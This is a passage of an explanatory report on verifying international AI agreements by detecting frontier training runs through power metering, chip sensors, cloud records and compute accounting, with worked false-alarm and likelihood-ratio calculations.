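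The battery smooths fast swings better than slow ones. Suppose the grid company lets a rack change its power by at most 10% of its maximum per second. Under the control rule that Jensen and colleagues use, only about 4% of a swing that repeats every 2.5 seconds (0.4 Hz) would reach the grid, so a 15 MW swing would shrink to 0.6 MW. But about a third of a swing that repeats every 22 seconds would get through, as would most of a change that lasts several minutes.

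An official might therefore still notice when a smoothed training run starts, stops or pauses for a long time. These events are weaker evidence of training than a steady rhythm, because a customer can also start and stop a large inference job, and a sudden drop may only mean that the data center switched to backup power.

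## Measuring power at the data center to confirm training

Grid instruments measure a data center's power draw after batteries have smoothed it, and they don't capture the part supplied by on-site generators. A government with the legal right to install a meter could measure closer to the chips, where the power pattern that repeats with each training iteration is stronger and less mixed with other loads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes skipping sites that lack the capacity for a large run.

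### Where to put the meter

An inspector could measure power where it enters the site, at each rack, or on the cables that feed a single chip. Measuring closer to the chips takes more meters. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts the power of one of Nvidia's new 72-chip Vera Rubin racks at 190 to 230 kilowatts. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power would therefore have about 435 to 526 racks and 31,000 to 38,000 chips.

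| Position | Devices for 100 MW | What the readings cover | Who controls the readings | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site's power input | A few | All computers, cooling and other equipment together | Inspector | Utility's cooperation, or entry to the site |
| Rack | About 435 to 526 | 72 chips and the rack's other equipment | Inspector | Entry to the computer halls |
| Cable to one chip | 31,000 to 38,000 | One chip, up to millions of times a second | Inspector | Permission to open the servers |
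| Sensors built into the chip | None | One chip's power, temperature, memory use and more, about once a second | Whoever runs the machine's software | A data feed from the operator or cloud provider |

An inspector with only a site meter has to estimate the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment and subtract it from the reading, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Meters closer to the chips avoid most of the error in that estimate. Baker and colleagues suggest one sensor per rack as a compromise if the parties can accept a less precise result.

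Legal access also becomes harder as measurement moves closer to the chips. A utility already has equipment at the grid connection, so it could perhaps add a faster meter without entering the building. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect that probes on individual chips would need their own regulation and probably continuous monitoring on site. Developers would also have reason to object, because other researchers have recovered the structure and even the parameters of AI models from physical signals such as a chip's magnetic field.

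To protect these secrets, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the meters on site while the owner watches, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could also examine a random sample of the meters for hidden functions. The inspectors would need packaging that reveals tampering and would have to check the building for unmetered cables and generators.

Reading meters on site would delay confirmation. If inspectors visited once a month, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s could finish before anyone looked at the data, even if software in the meter could have identified it within minutes.

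Built-in sensors avoid the installation work, but their value depends on who controls the software. A cloud provider can usually trust readings from machines it rents out, because the customer doesn't control the underlying system. A developer that owns its data center controls all of the software and could falsify the readings. For that case, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls for tamper-resistant sensors, signed readings and a way to verify the monitoring software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends existing chip counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers, and separate monitoring processors in sealed enclosures for international agreements.

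The meter's position also matters at sites that use batteries to keep power swings within the grid's limits. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an inspector could put the meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which charge and discharge in time with the training run. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meters have to go there too.

### Tests on individual chips

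Rahman and Tajdari tested the built-in sensors during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data center chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Software read nine measurements from each chip once a second. The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and separated training from everything else with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer.

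On runs not used to build it, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of those that did not. Its alarms were correct 97% of the time, partly because more than half of the data came from training. If only one window in 100 contained training, about three quarters of the alarms would be false at the same error rates.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, which a regulator would need because new chips arrive every year. When the researchers left one chip model out of the training data and then tested on it, accuracy on ordinary workloads was at least 99.4%, whichever model they left out. However, the largest machines in the study had eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

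Gargiulo and Kulp measured current from outside the chip, so their readings did not depend on the operator's software. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including leaving the chip idle.

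The classifier first decided whether a recording came from AI work, then whether that work was training or inference. It was 97% accurate on language models left out of its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits that step more than calculation speed does, so the chip's current becomes noticeably quieter.

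The probe could be much slower and still work. Accuracy was about 95% when the researchers reduced the data to 38,000 readings a second. But they had made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update, so a large run with long updates would need longer recordings.

A more serious gap is that the inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the generation of answers, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. Even the results for prompts may not carry over to other recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two published versions of the classifier on new recordings from an H200. One version misclassified 2.4% of prompt processing as training, and the other misclassified all of it. An official would have to test any such classifier on the site's own ordinary work before relying on it.

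Deliberate disguise can lower detection rates, but it generally costs the operator extra computation.

### Recognizing training from a whole site's power

Kimpson and colleagues studied metering power where it enters the site. They had no measurements from a large facility, so they simulated its power draw using Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference. They let the iteration rate drift because real runs slow down when chips overheat or network links become congested.

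The researchers compared 200 simulated five-minute recordings in which a large training run took up 90% of the AI load with 200 in which inference took its place. Small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the other 10% in both groups. Their software splits each recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds, calculates a frequency spectrum for each piece, and looks for a strong peak that moves slowly from one piece to the next. It scores each possible path through the spectra as

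$$V = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j - \lambda \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right].$$

Here *N* is the number of pieces, and *L* measures how far the spectrum at the chosen frequency stands above its typical level. *k* is the position of that frequency, counted in steps of 0.0625 Hz, and λ is the penalty for each step the path moves. The software keeps the path with the highest score. A training run scores well because its peak stays strong and moves little. With inference, the path has to keep jumping between random peaks, and the penalties lower its score.

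The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the recordings without a large run would exceed it. At that false-alarm rate, the software detected every undisguised run when the drift was moderate and 96% when it was largest. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The method needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Most governments would probably find it harder to get permission to install the meter than to buy it.

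The study's weakest part is its model of inference, which the researchers have not checked against measurements. The 1% false-alarm rate would apply to a real site only if the site's ordinary work resembled the simulation.

They also simulated several regular loads that involved no training, including inference requests arriving in waves and a repeating non-AI calculation. The classifiers in this test mislabelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. Some real inference could have a similar rhythm, for example when a group of servers only processes prompts under constant demand.

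Chips can also produce regular power swings of their own. On a real A100, an older Nvidia chip, the power-management system caused swings at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, which includes the 0.4 Hz rhythm Dominion found in Virginia. Swings from thousands of independent chips would largely cancel, so they are unlikely to explain the Virginia case. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each site's known rhythms, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves. Inspectors would need access to the site's equipment to compile the list.

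None of the four detection studies tested its method on a working frontier data center. Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to measure a real training run on many chips, but they don't yet have the equipment.

### Checking the operator's declaration

An inspector could also ask the operator to declare what its chips will do and then check for anything else. Kimpson tested this on one H200 chip, whose declared work was generating text, processing prompts and sitting idle. The software learned from recordings of the chip's current during that work, with no examples of training, and flagged current that looked different. To avoid reacting to a single odd reading, it raised an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive time windows.

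Kimpson tested the monitor on a separate day of recordings that included 192 undeclared training episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The recordings cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. An alarm was already active when 47 of those 188 began. For the remaining 141, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was generating text for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but half an hour is so short that the true rate during generation could still be as high as six an hour.

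An alarm from this monitor means the work was undeclared, but it may not have been training. When the chip did undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

The method also depends on reference recordings that are complete and contain no training. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the references, the monitor flagged all of it. In a rougher check, the monitor used references from a single day and flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. An inspector would therefore have to record every declared activity over several days and make sure no training took place during the recordings. The inspector should also run known training occasionally to check that the monitor still flags it.

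Kimpson used a single small model with 168 million parameters. A company serving dozens of large models would have much more to declare and record, and the study doesn't show how well the method would work at that scale.

### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a five-minute test runs 288 times a day. At a site without a large training run, an official should expect

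$$\frac{24 \times 60}{5} \times 0.01 = 2.88$$

false alarms a day. If the windows are independent, there is a 94% chance of at least one. Across the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, there would be about 285 a day, so a single alarm is almost worthless as evidence.

The number of alarms over a whole day is much more informative. At a 96% detection rate, an undisguised training run would set off about 276 of the 288 tests. An official could investigate only sites with more than ten alarms in a day. A site without a large run would exceed ten alarms by chance on about one day in 5,000. With 99 such sites, the official would investigate one by mistake about every eight weeks.

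Kimpson and colleagues use a method that doesn't have to wait for the end of the day. For each window, they calculate *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large run that scored at least as high. They convert it into a measure of evidence,

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}},$$

and multiply the values from successive windows. The software raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If a window scores higher than all 5,000, its *e* is about 35, and two such windows in a row give 1,250. A very clear run could therefore trigger an alarm after ten minutes. An average window has a *p* of about 0.5 and an *e* of about 0.7, which lowers the product.

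In principle, this keeps the chance of a false alarm at a site below 0.1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the software raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. But the limit is guaranteed only if the windows are independent. A regular batch job at a site could trigger the test all day, and more hours of the same data would make the official more confident in the wrong answer.

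Monitoring chips individually greatly increases the number of false alarms. At the rate in Kimpson's test, one every 8.8 hours, a site with 31,000 chips would produce about 84,000 a day. An official would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, which a frontier run should cause. Nobody in these studies has tried this.

### Measuring how much computation took place

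Even if an official is sure that a site is training a model, the run may be too small to matter, and the rhythm of its power use doesn't show how large it is. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference useful but too coarse to verify compliance with most rules on its own.

Total energy seems a better guide, because every operation uses some. But Kimpson and colleagues, who studied how much computation an operator could leave undeclared, found that the energy per operation varies too much to give a precise count. On A100s, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

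The researchers calculated the most undeclared computation that a power reading could fail to rule out:

$$C_{\text{undeclared}} \leq \frac{\Delta E_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E_{\text{overhead}}}{r_{\min}}.$$

The two terms in the numerator are the uncertainty in how much energy the declared work needed and the uncertainty in how much energy the chip used for anything other than computing. The denominator is the least energy an undeclared operation could take. The undeclared work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

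With power readings and a verified number format for the declared work, the upper limit on extra computation was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which is the most operations of the declared kind it could perform in the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform some other kinds of operation faster. This worst case may be impossible to reach, but in real tests the researchers matched the energy of a run of only the declared work while doing extra computation worth 0.41 of capacity. Power alone is therefore a weak check on the amount of extra computation.

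The inspector can tighten the limit by rerunning the declared work on trusted computers and measuring the energy it needs. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it. The last column applies the A100 results to 100,000 H100s running for 29 days, which is only a rough guide because the researchers did not test H100s.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Limit as a share of capacity | Undeclared computation on 100,000 H100s (FLOP) |
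|---|---|---|
| Power readings and a verified number format | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Energy needed to run the declared work again | 0.34 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI calculations in the study | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| The chips were in use, not cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

If all these conditions hold, the inspector could rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁵, the EU's notification threshold. Without them, even the larger run could go unnoticed. Re-running the work also helps only if the inspector knows the chips' original clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. Otherwise the limit stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for finding the clock speed.

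*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, proposes that operators commit to records of their computations in advance and that inspectors recompute only a random sample. If 1% of the records were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time.

Inspectors could also count chip-hours, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and compare them with the declared work. Suppose meters show that 100,000 H100s were active for 500 hours, or 50 million chip-hours, and the developer declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilization, that run would take about 35 million chip-hours. The other 15 million could cover a second run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But if inefficient software limited the declared run to 28% utilization, that run would account for nearly all of the chip-hours, and an inspector who assumed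 40% would wrongly suspect a second one.

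## Combining the signals into a judgment

An official who has collected all this evidence has to decide how much weight to give each piece. The table compares the main signals.

| Signal | What it shows | Typical error | Warning or delay | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Chips that a foreign buyer may receive | Upper limit, because the exporter may ship fewer | Before shipment | Capacity |
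| Chip sales estimates | Chips sold, by model and company | Factor of 1.5 for most totals | One to four months after delivery | Capacity |
| Permits and satellite images | Size of the site | Factor of 1.4 in IT power, more if the cooling type is wrong | Permits: months or years ahead. Images: up to months old | Capacity |
| Grid connection requests | Power that a developer wants | Very large, because many projects are never built | Years ahead, or about six months at the final study | Future capacity |
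| Cloud customer records | The tenant and how many chips it rents | Small for chip counts, but resellers can hide the user | Weeks or months ahead for a new rental, no warning under an old lease | Capacity, partly purpose |
| Electricity meter | Average power draw | About 10 percentage points of activity if idle power is uncertain, more if the site's size is | Days, or weeks for a monthly bill | Activity |
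| Thermal images | Which turbines or coolers are running | No measure of how hard each one is working | Days to weeks | Activity |
| Water use | Heat removed by evaporation | Factor of 5 if the cooling type is unknown | Weeks | Activity |
| Synchrophasor records | Repeating power swings | Factor of 4 in the size of the run, unknown false-alarm rate | Minutes once the official has the data | Activity, possibly purpose |
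| Fast meter at the site | Repeating power swings, before they reach the grid | 4% of runs missed and 1% false alarms per five minutes, in simulation | Minutes with a live feed, up to a month without | Activity and purpose |
| Sensors on each chip | Training or other work on that chip | 2 to 3% of readings wrong in small tests | Under a minute with a live feed | Activity and purpose |
| Developer's own figures | Whatever the developer reports | Unknown without an audit | Often months | Purpose |

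These errors have different consequences. If an official gets a site's IT power wrong by a factor of 1.4, a possible run could take 40% longer than expected or about 29% less time. A false alarm from a detector indicates a run that isn't happening.

### Why capacity predicts training poorly

An official could count every chip at a site correctly and still not know whether a large training run was under way, because developers use their chips for many other things. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on inference. Most of the remaining $5 billion went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs that produced the models OpenAI released.

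The newest figures are for Anthropic. Downing puts its computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, mostly for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final runs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in one week, about 6% of the research computing went to safety work and 12% to research that AI carried out itself. Neither share measures how much went into a single large run.

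Spending has since risen. You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. On H100s at 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost

$$69{,}000{,}000 \times \$2 \approx \$139 \text{ million},$$

or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Anthropic could start or cancel such a run without much effect on its total chip count or electricity use. A perfect estimate of its capacity would therefore tell an official almost nothing about whether the run was happening.

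Developers could publish the missing breakdown. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing and publish the share that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the figures. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company normally uses 66% of its computing to make its models more capable. During an agreed slowdown, it cuts that share to 20% and raises the share for serving customers to 51%. Its data centers could look the same from outside before and during the slowdown.

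Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could keep the audit's error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, the error in a quarter with $10 billion of computing would be $600 million, enough for four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. An audit could therefore show that a company had slowed down overall and still miss several frontier runs.

An official watching from outside has to decide what counts as improving a model's capabilities, as an auditor with full access would, but with much less information. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

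### How reinforcement learning mixes training with inference

Dean and Larsen classify the attempts a model produces during reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with coding agents and evaluations. They also have a category for customer conversations that a developer later uses for training. When the chips answer those customers, nobody outside the company can know whether the answers will become training data, and the developer may not have decided yet.

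Reinforcement learning's resemblance to inference matters more if it makes up a large share of training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thinks it had almost caught up with pretraining in scale by the time of xAI's Grok 4. If it accounted for nearly half of Grok 4's estimated 145 days of training, an official might have seen 75 days of steady training rhythm followed by 70 days that looked much like inference, and could easily have concluded that training was over after the first 75.

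The official would then have missed a stage that can greatly improve a model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different data, and the tests behind the index used varying settings, so small differences in score may not mean much, though the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

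A developer may also keep training an old model instead of starting a new one. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on LessWrong, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pretraining. If he is right, an official who waits for a clear start and finish may see several bursts of training and have to work out which belong to the same model.

### Runs that span several sites

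Epoch AI predicted that most training runs would stay in one data center, reasoning that data centers were growing fast enough to hold them. It started from the 100,000 H100s used for Grok 4, assumed fivefold growth a year, and calculated that the largest run would need about 2.5 million H100s within two years. It expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to have twice that capacity. Training in one place is also simpler, because a connection between distant buildings adds a point of failure.

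Fairwater's full opening has since slipped to 2028, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is now small for the biggest sites. Colossus 2 could finish one in about two days, so a developer with a site like that doesn't need to split the work. As Epoch AI points out, a developer might still spread a run across several places to use their spare power capacity. It might also do so to avoid attention.

Suppose a company splits a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among four sites, each with 25,000 H100s. In 29 days, each site performs 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and draws about 33 MW. An official who checks each site separately against a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would clear all four. Grouping the sites by tenant would avoid this mistake if the cloud records list the real tenant.

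Power records might also show that the sites are working together. If the chips at all four exchange results after every step, their power use should rise and fall at the same rate, and a breakdown at one site should make the others pause too. Four data centers that repeatedly pause together are probably working on the same job, unless a grid fault affected them all. The developer could avoid this pattern by letting each site train alone for many steps before combining the results. This would also reduce the data sent between sites, though the model might learn less from the same amount of computation.

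Reinforcement learning is easier to split across buildings. The chips that generate attempts mainly need an updated copy of the model from time to time, and they send back mostly text. A developer could update the model in one building and generate attempts in three others. The official might recognize training only in the first building and underestimate the size of the run.

### Testing outside estimates against disclosure

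Outsiders rarely learn whether their estimates of training computation were right. But on December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

Nesov had published one of those estimates, and his correction shows where such an error can come from. He had worked out a plausible size for the Claude Opus 4 models from what Anthropic charges for them. He assumed 650 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token) and 120 training tokens per parameter. With the usual six operations per parameter and token, pretraining would take

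$$6 \times (650 \times 10^9)^2 \times 120 \approx 3 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov tried 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

$$6 \times (450 \times 10^9)^2 \times 60 \approx 7 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one. His estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The rest of the drop comes from his new assumption that Anthropic used a number format in which the chips run at half the speed. He chose the new figures to fit the disclosure, so they aren't an independent check on it. But they show that two reasonable-looking sets of assumptions can lead to estimates that differ by a factor of four, much more than the typical error in estimating a site's IT power.

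The mistake was in guessing how much of Anthropic's capacity a single model used, and no chip count or electricity bill could have corrected it. The disclosure doesn't show that anyone had miscounted the company's chips, which were enough for far larger runs.

Kaplan also wrote "most", so some of the models may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov suspects that the larger Mythos and Fable models did, and puts Fable 5.0 at about 3 × 10²⁶. An official could make the opposite mistake by concluding from the disclosure that Anthropic no longer does large runs.

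A developer might want its runs to look small if the law applies only to large ones. But IT之家 reports that Anthropic has been recommending a stricter rule since June, one that would lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This makes it less likely that the company published the figures to avoid regulation.

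Kaplan's charts also showed unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out three, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The public learned of the August model at least three months late, and only because Anthropic chose to publish the chart.

### Progress that hardware counts would miss

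Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released similar data. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of the company's models and acknowledged that this would help competitors. Log-perplexity is a form of pretraining loss:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

*N* is the number of tokens in a test text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

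*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examines how fast log-perplexity fell across 13 OpenAI models tested on text from the company's own code. Until early 2026, it fell by about 0.022 a year. From February, it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the newer rate means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

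The newer trend covers less than a year, and Radar Digital gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times. Scores on tests of what the models can do did not accelerate nearly as much. Even so, the hardware trend would not have led an official to expect such a change, because the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, with no comparable acceleration in early 2026.

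Better methods could explain the difference. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who thinks more efficient use of computing accounts for much of the acceleration in AI research. Officials can't detect a new training method in satellite images or shipping records.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and its hardware kept improving. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and use computing that was already available. A few larger runs, probably lasting three or four months each, would then account for the sudden progress.

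That explanation is plausible, and it implies that even an accurate chip count can be a poor guide to when larger pretraining runs will happen. An official who watched OpenAI's chips accumulate in 2024 and 2025 would have expected larger runs, but those came only after many of the chips had been in place for months.

### A worked example

To combine signals, an official can start with the odds that a site is training and multiply them by a number for each new piece of evidence. The number is called a likelihood ratio:

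$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{chance of the signal if the site is training}}{\text{chance of the signal if it is not}}.$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for real frontier sites. Suppose 20% of sites of a certain size and type are running a large training job, so the odds for any one of them are 1 to 4.

The official then learns that the site's electricity use is high. If this is true of 90% of sites with a large training job and 75% of those without, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. Next, a meter finds a persistent training rhythm, which multiplies the odds by 10:

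$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1.2 \times 10 = 3.$$

The odds are now 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Almost all of the increase comes from the rhythm. High electricity use alone would have raised the probability only from 20% to 23%, because a busy inference site also uses a lot of electricity.

Kimpson and colleagues detected 96% of simulated runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, which would give a multiplier of 96 for a single five-minute recording. The multiplier of 10 is lower because some sites may do other work with a similar rhythm every day. If one in ten sites without a large training job does such work, the multiplier can't exceed 10, however long the official watches.

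| Situation | Odds of a large training job | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any signals | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| High electricity use | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |
| High electricity use and a persistent rhythm | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Same, but the site has another job with that rhythm | 0.3 to 1 | 23% |
| Same rhythm counted twice by mistake | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| High electricity use, no rhythm found | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |
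| Both signals, starting from odds of 1 to 99 | 0.12 to 1 | 11% |

In the fourth row, the official discovers that the site processes stored customer requests in regular batches. These would produce the rhythm with or without training, so the rhythm's likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the probability returns to 23%. The site may still be training, but the official needs a different kind of evidence, such as readings from individual racks.

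The fifth row shows how an official can count the same evidence twice when two signals share a source. Suppose a utility reports the rhythm, and a second agency sends a report based on the same synchrophasor recording. An official who multiplies by 10 again gets odds of 30 to 1. The second report added no evidence, so the odds should have stayed at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. News stories that repeat one company announcement, or two site estimates based on the same permit, can cause the same mistake.

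Even the first two signals overlap a little. A site can have large power swings only if it draws a lot of power, so the swings may already imply the high electricity use. Without the factor of 1.2, the odds would be 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%. The double counting hardly matters here, but it could matter a lot with two strong signals.

A missing rhythm is weaker evidence than a visible one. If batteries or software hide the rhythm at half of all sites, the official would detect it at 50% of sites with a large training job and at 5% of the others, which still gives a ratio of 10. But the ratio for finding no rhythm is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. At a site with high electricity use, finding none would therefore lower the probability of a large training job only from 23% to 14%, or about one in seven.

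The last row shows why the starting odds matter. An official who screens a hundred sites to find one training run should start with odds of 1 to 99, and the same two signals then raise the probability to only 11%. Cloud records can improve these starting odds, since a large training job is more likely where a frontier developer rents the whole building than where dozens of small customers share it. At Colossus 1, the odds should have dropped when Anthropic leased the site for inference in May 2026.

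### Are large runs still conspicuous?

Optimists point out that frontier AI depends on some of the largest construction projects in the world. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The top of that range is about 90% of the average power generated in the United Kingdom, so only a few countries could support an industry of this size. About 3,000 people were building Stargate's Abilene site in July 2025, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. Epoch AI concludes that such a project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was.

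Anthropic makes a similar argument for measuring computing in its September 2026 proposal, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A government can count chips and inspect buildings, but it has no comparable way to measure good ideas.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that a run no longer needs the whole site. The commenter backslashN calls Kaplan's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If 10,000 H100s are enough for a dangerous run in a month, there may be far too many clusters to monitor. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects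 would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

In the optimists' favour, the most capable models may still need much more computing than the average Claude model. Nesov argues that monitoring can work if dangerous capabilities appear only in the largest runs. He estimates that the newest training methods make computing about three times as effective. A developer would then need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0, compared with the 3 × 10²⁶ he estimates for the original. That would take about 100,000 H100s running for a month, which would be conspicuous.

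He expects Anthropic's next larger model to need around 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would take 434 days to train it. A million could do it in 43 days but would draw about 1.3 gigawatts. An official could easily find a site that large, but would still have to work out whether it was training the new model or serving customers. They could do that with a short list of sites and perhaps an inspector at each one.

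The optimists can also argue that a secret project would need far more hardware than its final run requires if it had to discover its own methods, because developers use most of their research computing on experiments. This argument is strong if the project is trying to lead the field, but much weaker if it copies published methods, which Plan A would make available to everyone. Further efficiency gains would also reduce the hardware needed to match an existing model. After one more threefold gain, a month-long run to match Fable 5.0 would need about 33,000 H100s and draw 43 MW, less than many ordinary data centers.
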